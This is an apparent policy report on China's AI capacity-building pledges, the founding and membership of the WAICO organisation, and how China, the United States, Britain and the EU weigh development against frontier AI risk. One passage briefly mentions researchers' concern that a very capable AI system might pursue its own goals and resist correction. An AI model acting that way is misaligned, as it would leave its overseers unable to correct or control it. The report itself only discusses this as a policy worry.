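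*推进人工智能能力建设国际合作* (Wan, 2026) makes a similar point from inside the Chinese system. Wan is a researcher at Beijing Normal University's Belt and Road School, and the article appeared in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It recommends moving from short training abroad and occasional technical guidance to a regular supply of specialists trained in their own countries with local curricula, and teaching local staff to install, run and repair systems during projects. Wan presents these as next steps, and the People's Daily seldom prints open criticism of a leader's pledge, but a scholar would have little reason to recommend the changes if the existing courses were sufficient.

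The six cooperation centres would cover most of the developing world, with some overlap. Egypt, for instance, belongs to the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS. Xi did not say what the centres would do, where they would be or who would pay for them. At least one had a director by October 2026, when *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026) quoted Pan Jingyu as head of the centre for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping led by China and Russia. In November, Wan was still urging the government to build the six centres faster.

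MAZU may be the easiest of the three to judge, because a national weather service can compare MAZU's warnings with the storms that arrive. At the Shanghai conference, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, singled it out as a project that could bring tangible results soon, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). But "enable to use" could mean providing a login or giving years of help with weather stations, mobile alerts and forecasters' training, and only the second would do much for farmers in flood plains.

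Xi attached no budget to any of the pledges in his speech. He also did not say which were gifts, loans or sales, which is the first thing a finance ministry would ask about a data centre.

### Chinese chips and models abroad

Malaysia is the clearest example of a country building on Chinese technology. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from the Fudan centre, describes it as the first country in South-East Asia with a "sovereign full-stack" AI system, meaning one that a country controls from the hardware up to the applications. A Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs infrastructure on Chinese AI chips and uses open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Malaysia's national platform that supplies AI models to users and a national laboratory that trains specialists have adapted open models from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

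The word "sovereign" describes the system's data better than its technology. The chips and underlying models come from one foreign country, but Yao et al. stress that the adapted models are meant to keep Malaysia's data under its own control, and a model that runs on domestic machines need not send data abroad.

It is hard to measure how far other countries in South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America have done the same, because users of an open-weight model need not tell the developer what they do with it. Download counts include people who tried a model once and miss, for example, a ministry that got its copy from a local reseller. Visits to a chatbot's website are easier to count but leave out all use on private machines. Anyone estimating Chinese models' share in Kenya or Peru should specify which of these they are measuring, since the results could differ greatly.

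It is also unclear how much of this diffusion is part of the government's programme. Yao et al. list open-source models among the public goods that China provides, alongside training and digital infrastructure. But companies such as DeepSeek release their models to everyone for their own commercial reasons, and Malaysia would have had access to them without an Action Plan. The government can fairly take credit for allowing and encouraging the releases, but it has a weaker claim to count the results as aid.

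Beijing does want to bring the two closer together. On the day of Xi's speech, the planning commission and other departments published an action plan covering eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open-source development and training. Like the 2024 plan, it mostly sets out intentions. Wan suggests more specific steps, such as shared computing services, small data centres close to users, lightweight models, and an open-source zone for the BRICS countries. Lightweight models would suit poor countries better than large ones because they run on cheaper machines and use less electricity.

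Larger developing countries are already paying for much of their own AI capacity. According to Yao et al., Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) between 2024 and 2028, while India is assembling data sets for more than 22 of its languages and backing a domestic developer, Sarvam AI. Neither government needs a week of training in Beijing to begin. The programme probably matters most to countries without such budgets, but they are also the least able to use a free model because they lack the computers to run it.

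### What the UN and the West offer

The UN has spent two years considering how to finance AI capacity building. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General to report on voluntary ways to do this, taking into account a proposal from the UN's high-level advisory body for a Global Fund on AI. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* sets out the request and lists the report as completed by its September 2025 deadline. Meetings on the recommendations were due between September and December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.7*.

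The fund would depend on voluntary contributions, and governments looked mainly to companies and philanthropists to increase the investment. Like China's Action Plan, the proposal has the weakness that nobody would have to pay, although a multilateral fund could at least publish its accounts and let recipients choose their suppliers.

The Secretary-General's report distinguishes "financing", which includes loans, guarantees, equity and grants, from "funding", which the recipient does not pay back. A billion dollars of financing for data centres may therefore be mostly debt, owed for hardware that will be out of date within a few years. A training place in Shanghai is a smaller offer, but it creates no debt if China covers the costs.

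China also supports the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which the UN launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) names the Fudan centre as a founding member. China is one of several contributors to the network. In 2025, under South Africa's presidency, the G20 planned five AI innovation centres in Africa for agriculture, health care and education. These resemble the regional centres that Xi promised a year later.

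Washington's main offer is commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications, backed by federal loans and guarantees. The programme competes far more with China's chipmakers and cloud companies than with its Foreign Ministry's workshops. Buyers get the most advanced hardware but are expected to commit to American suppliers, and governments that cannot afford the package gain little.

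These public offers are all small compared with private spending. Gill told the Shanghai conference that global AI-related investment was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, much of it in infrastructure. Brazil's four-year plan is less than 0.5% of that. So neither China's 5,000 places nor a voluntary UN fund is likely to narrow the AI divide by much, though either could help a particular ministry or hospital.

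### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Critics say the programme ties developing countries to Chinese technology. A government buys Chinese chips or cloud services, perhaps on credit. Its engineers learn the accompanying software and write their own programs to match. After a few years, changing supplier means replacing the machines, retraining the staff and rewriting the programs, so the original seller can raise prices and its government can ask for favours.

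Some Chinese scholars take the danger seriously. Yao et al. write that cooperation should go beyond equipment purchases, platform access and short training courses, and that the aim is "not to create new forms of technological dependency". They fear that developing countries will remain suppliers of data and buyers of finished products while others build the models and write the rules. They have American companies at least partly in mind, but the warning applies to any seller. It deserves attention because their centre helps to run Chinese training and has good reason to speak well of it.

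Defenders of the programme reply that poor countries were already dependent and now have a choice. Pan told Hu that affordable, open Chinese models had challenged the dominance of a few global technology giants and offered the Global South a chance to leapfrog. Pan runs one of the programme's centres and is not neutral, but the economic argument is sound. A second supplier lowers prices even for a government that never buys from it, because an American company that knows about the Chinese offer will have to improve its own. It also gives a country an alternative if export controls cut it off from American chips, which can happen for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

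Each argument is right about a different part of the technology. A government that uses an open-weight model is in a strong position, because it can run the model on its own machines and switch when a better one appears. It depends on the supplier only for new versions, which a company could stop releasing openly. Buyers of chips and cloud services depend more on the supplier, because they need spare parts, software updates and often the supplier's own engineers. The critics' case is strongest for these products, and it applies equally to American hardware.

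A week of lectures for one official does not bind a ministry to anything, so the charge that China is buying influence with its workshops overestimates what they can do. The workshops might matter indirectly, if an official who has met three Chinese vendors and no others later writes the tender for a national data centre.

Much then depends on the contracts. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, praised China's approach to AI when speaking to Hu at Xiong'an, but insisted that communities should keep control of their data and share in the value created from it. A recipient could also ask for the right to run the system without the supplier, training for local engineers to repair it, and software that works on more than one make of chip. Wan recommends involving local firms in building and running projects and respecting each country's control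 of its data, which would meet some of these conditions.

Gill proposed a practical remedy for the weak bargaining position of small buyers. Developing countries that have already built data centres would record what they learned, so that other governments could compare budgets, technologies, suppliers and consultants before signing contracts. This would cost very little and would help ministries deal with American suppliers as much as with Chinese ones.

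## Does China speak for developing countries on AI?

Chinese officials describe their AI programme as something developing countries asked for. In June 2026, a month before WAICO's founding, CGTN (2026) presented the planned organisation as China's response to "the call of the Global South". This could mean that China wants the same things as other developing countries, or that those countries have authorised it to negotiate for them. The difference matters in any bargain over AI because China cannot make promises on behalf of countries that merely share its interests.

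### The 143 sponsors

China's agenda drew its broadest support in July 2024, when 143 governments, by Wang Yi's count, sponsored resolution 78/311 on capacity building. That is about three-quarters of the UN's members. Sponsoring a resolution shows more support than staying silent, because a sponsor puts its name to the text before the vote. Such wide sponsorship is good evidence that most governments want help with AI and were content for China to lead on the request.

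Sponsorship of China's July resolution is poor evidence that China has a mandate to speak for developing countries. The United States and several of its closest allies also sponsored it, and none of them wanted China to represent them. If sponsorship gave a country the right to speak for the sponsors, the United States would have gained that right in March, when more than 120 governments, including China's, sponsored its resolution on AI. Sponsorship also does not show support for China's claim to equal rights, because the final text left that claim out.

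Joining an international organisation is a better test, because a government has to sign a binding agreement, usually needs approval at home to ratify it, and may annoy a rival power.

### What WAICO's members signed

WAICO's founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and exists to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

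TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026) summarises the Brazilian government's more practical account of WAICO's work. The organisation will match members that need AI products or skills with members that can supply them. It will also support training, help members coordinate their national strategies, share good practice and encourage joint research, including open-source projects. Its objectives include narrowing the gap in access to AI and cooperating on AI risks. It has legal personality, so it can sign contracts and employ staff in its own name.

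*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions, followed by making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Common standards would help a small country that wants to combine equipment from several suppliers. They would also help countries whose companies already meet them, and among WAICO's members those companies are mostly Chinese.

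China's ministry and Brazil's government described what WAICO is for, but neither explained how members will make decisions or who will fund it. These rules will largely determine whose views the organisation expresses. If every member has one vote, and members together choose the director and approve the budget, its positions would represent the membership as a whole. If China pays most of the costs and supplies most of the staff, WAICO could end up closer to a Chinese aid agency with foreign members. Many international bodies fall between the two, with equal votes for members but one dominant donor.

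The organisation was not yet operating in autumn 2026. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). Three days later, Xinhua reported, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and would push for the organisation to begin operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The other members had therefore signed the agreement but not yet ratified it.

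### Who joined

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a global AI co-operation body in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese ministry named only five of the foreign signatories: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, added Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and gave totals of ten African and twelve Asian countries without naming them. The RCC's list adds Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

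| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ten countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and probably five others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

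These signatures make 37. In November Guo gave the number of founding members as 38, so one more country had presumably joined by then.

Membership has grown quickly, considering that no government had publicly joined in the year after China proposed the organisation. The number of members also understates how many people live in them, because some are very large countries. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil have about 750 million people between them, and Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania are large too.

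Even so, most developing countries have not joined. At least four members (Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia) do not belong to the Group of 77, so at most 34 of the group's 134 countries, about a quarter, have joined WAICO. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many of them evidently attended without signing, although some may have been waiting for instructions or parliamentary approval.

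The members' officials varied in rank. Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister who is also foreign minister, while Vietnam's acting head of mission in Beijing signed on its behalf. Rank is at best a rough guide to enthusiasm, but it suggests that joining was a minor decision for some governments.

### Who stayed out

India is the most important absentee. Neither the Chinese ministry nor Reuters mentioned India, and a signature from China's main rival for leadership of the Global South would have been major news. India likely stayed out because it has a long-running border dispute with China, has restricted Chinese technology companies at home, and wants to lead on AI itself. It hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting, in February 2026.

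Mexico and Argentina almost certainly stayed out as well. Reuters reported ten African and twelve Asian signatories and named six from elsewhere, which accounts for 28 of the 29, and the last is probably China itself. Argentina's choice fits its lone vote alongside the United States at the UN in December 2025. Mexico sells most of its exports to the United States, so it has an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over a new Chinese organisation. These reasons are inferred from each country's situation, because governments rarely explain why they have not signed something.

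It is harder to judge how well WAICO represents Africa. Thirteen African countries, about a quarter of the African Union's members, had signed by the end of July, but China's ministry did not name the first ten. WAICO would have a much better claim to speak for the continent if those ten included Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia than if they were all small economies.

### Brazil and the members of both camps

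Brazil signed, although the government said full accession would depend on its internal procedures, including ratification. Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) identifies her in a photograph of the ceremony. Her ministry handles digital government, so Brazil may have signed with public services in mind as much as geopolitics.

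The Brazilian press presented the decision as a contest. León (2026), in *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA*, for the public news agency Agência Brasil, contrasts WAICO with Pax Silica, the American grouping on AI supply chains. Correio do Brasil went further, announcing in the headline *Brasil rejeita 'Pax Silica', e integra governança global de IA* (2026) that Brazil had rejected the American project. The government's position is more cautious. According to Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), it has argued in international forums that Brazil should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western, and that it will talk to every initiative that helps it build digital sovereignty.

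Brazil works on AI with China and with other partners. Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced a partnership with Huawei and iFlytek to expand Brazil's supercomputing and develop Portuguese-language models. Earlier that year, Brazil had launched a network with India to use AI and public digital systems on climate problems in developing countries, according to the website of COP30, the 2025 climate conference. China is not part of that network. Brazil and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a body tied to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies.

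Brazilian specialists who favour WAICO want the same freedom of action. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, told China's state news agency, Xinhua, that Brazil should form a closer alliance with China but develop its own strategy. He added that Brazil would benefit fully only if it built up its own infrastructure and kept control of its data.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a small group of partners that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The initiative is meant to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and computing power for AI among countries that Washington trusts. It offers little to countries without chip factories, important minerals or large sums to invest, a group that includes most of the Global South.

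A government can join both groups, because one deals with supply chains and the other with cooperation and training. Kazakhstan appears to have done so. It has minerals that chipmakers need, which interests Washington, and it shares a long border and trades heavily with China. Its minister for AI signed the WAICO agreement, but joining both groups hardly amounts to choosing China as its representative in disputes with the United States.

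South-East Asia is similarly divided. Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore helped to found Pax Silica. All five belong to ASEAN, a regional bloc that could not easily endorse either grouping.

### What developing-country governments ask for

China's language on access to AI is close to that of many developing countries. In Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77's leaders rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back developing countries, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced a month later, used the same phrase. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders signed a declaration on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* describes its aim as fair and open access for all countries, whatever their level of development. India and South Africa belong to BRICS, so the declaration is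 better evidence of common ground than WAICO's membership.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of July 2024 also puts development first. African ministers wanted investment, skills, data and computing power on the continent, and AI that reflects African languages and priorities. Much of this matches China's 2024 Action Plan, but the African strategy came two months earlier and is open to partners of every kind. South Africa made AI for sustainable development a theme of its 2025 G20 presidency.

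China and the African Union agree on what poor countries lack. They may agree less on who should supply it, because African governments want several suppliers and eventually their own industry, while Chinese companies want to be the main supplier.

These governments do worry about risk, though seldom about the catastrophic kind:

- The African Union's ministers were concerned with bias, disinformation, lost jobs and damage to African cultures.
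- ASEAN's voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024), which its members extended to generative AI a year later, deals with harms such as false answers, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.
- Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 of serious consequences for democracy if AI remained uncontrolled "in the hands of few actors", in remarks that O Mundo Diplomático reported.

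Vieira's warning applies to Chinese companies as well as American ones. A government that fears concentrated power over AI has some reason to welcome Chinese competition, because it reduces that concentration, but no reason to want China to negotiate the rules on its behalf. Vieira asked for adequate representation of developing countries, which means giving them their own seats.

India and Kenya have shown more interest in frontier risk. India's *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 state that responsible innovation should, other things being equal, take priority over cautious restraint. The Indian government nonetheless listed loss of control among the risks, and it has set up an AI safety institute. Kenya, India and Nigeria all signed the Bletchley Declaration. In November 2024 Kenya became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which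 brings together government bodies that test advanced models. China was not a founding member. Kenya therefore chose to work with Britain and the United States on testing frontier models.

Developing countries have no common position on catastrophic AI risk, so China cannot represent one. Most of their governments give this risk lower priority than development, some take part in work on it, and hardly any have said what limits on frontier models they would accept. They do share a view on access to technology, and China expresses it fairly accurately.

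The Group of 77 also speaks through its own chair, which rotates among Africa, Asia and Latin America. The chair delivers statements on behalf of "the Group of 77 and China" after the members have negotiated them. This process gives the chair the authority to speak for 134 countries. China takes part in it, but its ambassador has no more right than Togo's to speak for the rest.

### Is China a developing country?

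China's claim to speak for developing countries rests partly on being one of them. Its income per person in 2024 was about a sixth of America's and more than ten times Tanzania's. Until recently it also claimed the benefits of that status at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where countries decide for themselves whether they are developing. Those that are may ask for "special and differential treatment", such as longer deadlines and smaller tariff cuts.

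On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Chinese trade officials added that China remained a developing country and kept its existing rights. The United States had long argued that the world's largest exporter should not claim the same allowances as poor countries, and many economists agreed.

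The announcement makes it easier in one way for China to speak for developing countries on AI, since China will no longer compete with poorer countries for new concessions. But China is also conceding that its needs now differ from theirs. It still claims the political identity of a developing country, but it no longer has the economic case for that identity because it has stopped asking for the treatment that developing countries receive.

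Johanna Costigan, an editor at Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, called Beijing's claim "increasingly strained" by its economic power. The comment appeared in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's forum on the 2026 Shanghai conference. Costigan also doubted that China would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences, citing Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data. It is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

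China's claim to speak for developing countries is most strained in AI. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a large sample of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The rest of the world, including Europe and Japan, had the remaining 10 per cent. That puts China far ahead of any country in Africa or Latin America. In February 2025 one Chinese company, Alibaba, promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than ten times what Brazil's government, which is rich by the standards of the Global South, plans to spend on AI over four years.

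China is therefore on both sides of the AI divide. Its companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, and other developing countries nearly faced similar limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including India and Brazil, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. These countries shared Beijing's complaint about chip restrictions. But China also wants to sell them its own chips, models and cloud services, which makes it a supplier as well.

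### Supporters and sceptics

Supporters of China's role can point out that UN Secretary-General António Guterres went to Shanghai and posed with the signatories after the ceremony. His presence gave WAICO a respectability that a purely Chinese event would have lacked, and it suggests that he saw the organisation as compatible with the UN's own work. But a Secretary-General answers to all UN members and cannot appoint one to represent others. The same month, the UN had opened its Global Dialogue in Geneva, where every government can speak for itself.

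A better argument is that neither the UN nor Washington has offered much to governments that cannot pay. WAICO accepted Laos and Togo as founding members. A small country that wants a say in an AI organisation from the beginning has very few alternatives, so it would be unfair to dismiss its decision to join as the result of Chinese pressure.

Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, accepted part of this argument in the DigiChina forum. Schaefer thinks WAICO may appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made in institutions they did not build. Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have had little success, but calls this offer "more attractive than most". Schaefer also sees WAICO as a way to push the Global South towards Chinese technology, and wanted a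 broader range of countries to sign before believing it had momentum.

Schaefer wrote when there were 29 signatories. Later signatories, most significantly Vietnam and Tanzania, broadened the range a little, but they did not include India or any of the other large countries that had held back. The test is a fair one for WAICO's influence, but it is less useful for deciding whether China speaks for the members. Even with a hundred members, WAICO could be a place where governments go for training and equipment while keeping their views on everything else to themselves.

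WAICO's members would have to do something more specific to give China a mandate. They could adopt common positions by a vote that China might lose, then ask China, or preferably WAICO's director, to present them at the Global Dialogue. They could also let China negotiate for them on a defined subject, such as access to compute, and agree in advance to accept the result. Developing countries have occasionally done something like this in climate talks, through groups that appoint their own lead negotiators. WAICO's members have not done so on AI, and as long as only China has ratified the agreement, they have no working organisation through which to do it.

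## Do China and Western governments rank development and frontier risk differently?

The usual view that Western governments put frontier risk first and China puts development first described the autumn of 2023 fairly well, but it describes 2026 badly. In 2023, Britain opened a summit on catastrophic harm two weeks after Xi Jinping had called for equal rights to AI. The United States now mainly urges other countries to adopt AI and buy it from American companies, while Britain and the European Union still press for testing and human control. Xi has begun to warn about losing control of AI, though Chinese law requires fairly little of the companies where that could happen.

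Speeches are weak evidence of a ranking, because a leader can mention both subjects without giving anything up. A government's requirements for its own developers are better evidence, as are the subjects it raises with a rival when no developing country is present. By those measures, China and the United States look more alike than they do in their speeches.

### Xi on losing control of AI

In his Shanghai speech on 17 July 2026, Xi promised 5,000 training places and made four main points. He began with innovation and open source, then covered safety, respect for different cultures, and global governance, which included capacity building for the Global South. The order is weak evidence of his priorities, but the safety passage was unusually substantial. Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would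 always stay under human control. Near the end, he added that governments should keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum on the conference, called this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI. Xi had raised a similar alarm in January, but about future technologies in general, at a closed study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed to the passage's placement, writing that safety used to appear at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI or receive "a dutiful nod" alongside other topics. Xi had also discussed AI safety at some length at a science and technology conference a few days earlier.

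Lu attributes the change mainly to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged behind, officials thought that rules on applications were enough and that the dangers of the underlying models were far off. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, those dangers are nearer, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with other people's concerns. Either motive would produce the same speech, and Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

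Arcesati was more cautious about what Xi meant. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used a broad notion of human control that included preserving human judgment and power. That is quite different from many Western researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue its own goals and resist correction. Arcesati saw the word "inherent" as the best clue that Xi shares some of that worry, because it suggests flaws in a model's design as well as misuse.

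Chinese specialists already knew the vocabulary. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, distinguished risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and indirect consequences of its use, such as lost jobs. It also covered AI escaping human control. Xi was therefore probably repeating a classification that officials had worked out beforehand, which makes the passage seem less like rhetoric for foreign guests.

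Right after the safety passage, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. Beijing usually makes this complaint about American restrictions on chips and investment. A Western official may think this request contradicts the safety passage, since a government that takes loss of control or AI-assisted attacks seriously has some reason to be careful about who gets the technology.

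They are consistent if Xi accepts risk as a reason to supervise developers but not as a reason to exclude countries. This position is attractive to governments that fear exclusion themselves. Its weakness is that "overstretching" has no agreed definition, so each government can call its own controls prudent and its rival's excessive. The word implies that some security restrictions are legitimate, and China uses such restrictions too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which also cut supplies to other countries, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

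### What Chinese developers have to do

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a system that could sway public opinion. No American federal law requires anything similar. But the assessment mostly covers what a system tells its users, especially on politics, so a chatbot could pass and still be good at finding weaknesses in a bank's software. The measures also exempt models that a company builds without offering them to the public in China.

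Later rules have not closed the gap. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, which helps against deception but does not address loss of control. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision for AI, but leaves the details to later regulations. The 2025 framework, which comes closest to addressing Xi's concerns, is voluntary.

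Lu said in July 2026 that China concentrates on the safety of applications and "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models on which other products run. By that account, Xi's words had not yet become requirements. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected that they would, most likely through more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may release.

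Tighter rules on AI models would not necessarily show that Beijing is worried about frontier risk. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open-source models, and says it is unclear whether officials fear unsafe models or the loss of valuable know-how to foreigners. A rule requiring developers to test for cyberattack or biological-weapons skills, and to withhold models that failed, would be good evidence of the first concern. Simply keeping the best models in China would fit either motive, and would be hard to reconcile with Xi's praise of open source, which Schaefer read as a sign that China isn't ready to give up the influence its free models bring.

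Much of the discussion at the Shanghai conference was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, heard participants ask whether agents should have legal status and liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from the factory to the scrapyard. These measures would help trace a machine and find someone responsible after an accident, but they would not show what a model can do before it is released.

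At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, a research academy under China's industry ministry launched an initiative asking organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate foundation models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution survey by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), mentions the initiative. It could give poorer countries access to tests they could not build, and it also puts Chinese institutions in a position to shape what the tests measure.

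### The American turn to adoption

The United States sent working-level officials to the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Katie Strickland of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy spoke for the United States and emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in the preparatory consultations to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Washington's emphasis on growth was therefore fairly close to the priorities of the other governments present, though it wants growth to come through American companies.

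President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes the same approach at home. It sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that it never mentions testing directly. Officials would get early access to a model, but the only stated purpose is to confirm that it belongs in the category. The standards agency that houses the government's main AI testing centre has only a consultative role.

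The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. So American officials test frontier models for dangerous abilities more directly than the published Chinese rules require, but the companies take part by agreement. It is unclear whether the June order will contribute to this work or operate separately.

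The administration can also be far less permissive than the order suggests. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings survey, called this an embargo and argued that it damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI. A presidential memorandum on national security, also from June, requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Washington plainly regards powerful models as a security matter, but it objects to standing rules, particularly ones that other governments would help write.

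The main American text on AI abroad is a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which takes a pro-growth approach. The United States and 34 other countries signed it in late June at a summit of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain grouping. The State Department then invited bids of $1 million to $50 million each for a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with a trial at Panama's ports. Panama might gain trade and some skills, but the project is mainly meant to serve the supply chain.

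At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump was arguing for freedom to develop and Xi for coordination on safety, the reverse of how their countries are usually portrayed. The reversal partly reflects the setting, since Xi was the host and had little to lose by asking for coordination. Neither leader proposed a limit on any model.

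### Britain and the European Union

The EU has gone furthest in writing frontier-risk controls into law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. In Geneva, Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues.

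But Europe also worries about falling behind. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring or credit scoring, by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. It also joined Pax Silica in June. The EU does not always put safety above growth. It has kept the rules on the largest models while giving companies more time to meet rules that affect many ordinary businesses. Those priorities are at least defensible for anyone mainly concerned with catastrophic risk.

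Britain has the opposite combination, with strong language and little law. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants such principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

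The G20 is a sensible place to try. China, the United States, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union are all members, so the Compact would reach governments that stayed out of WAICO and others that stayed out of Pax Silica. The phrase "beneficial use" also lets a developing country ask what it would gain by signing.

Governments may agree too easily that AI must stay under human control. Xi already says this, and American officials now say something similar about weapons. Arcesati's list of meanings shows that governments could all endorse control while meaning different things by it. Disclosure of incidents and independent checks would be harder to accept, because Beijing and Washington would have to let outsiders see their companies' failures. Burnham will probably learn more from the response to those two items than from endorsements of human control.

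### The US–China dialogue

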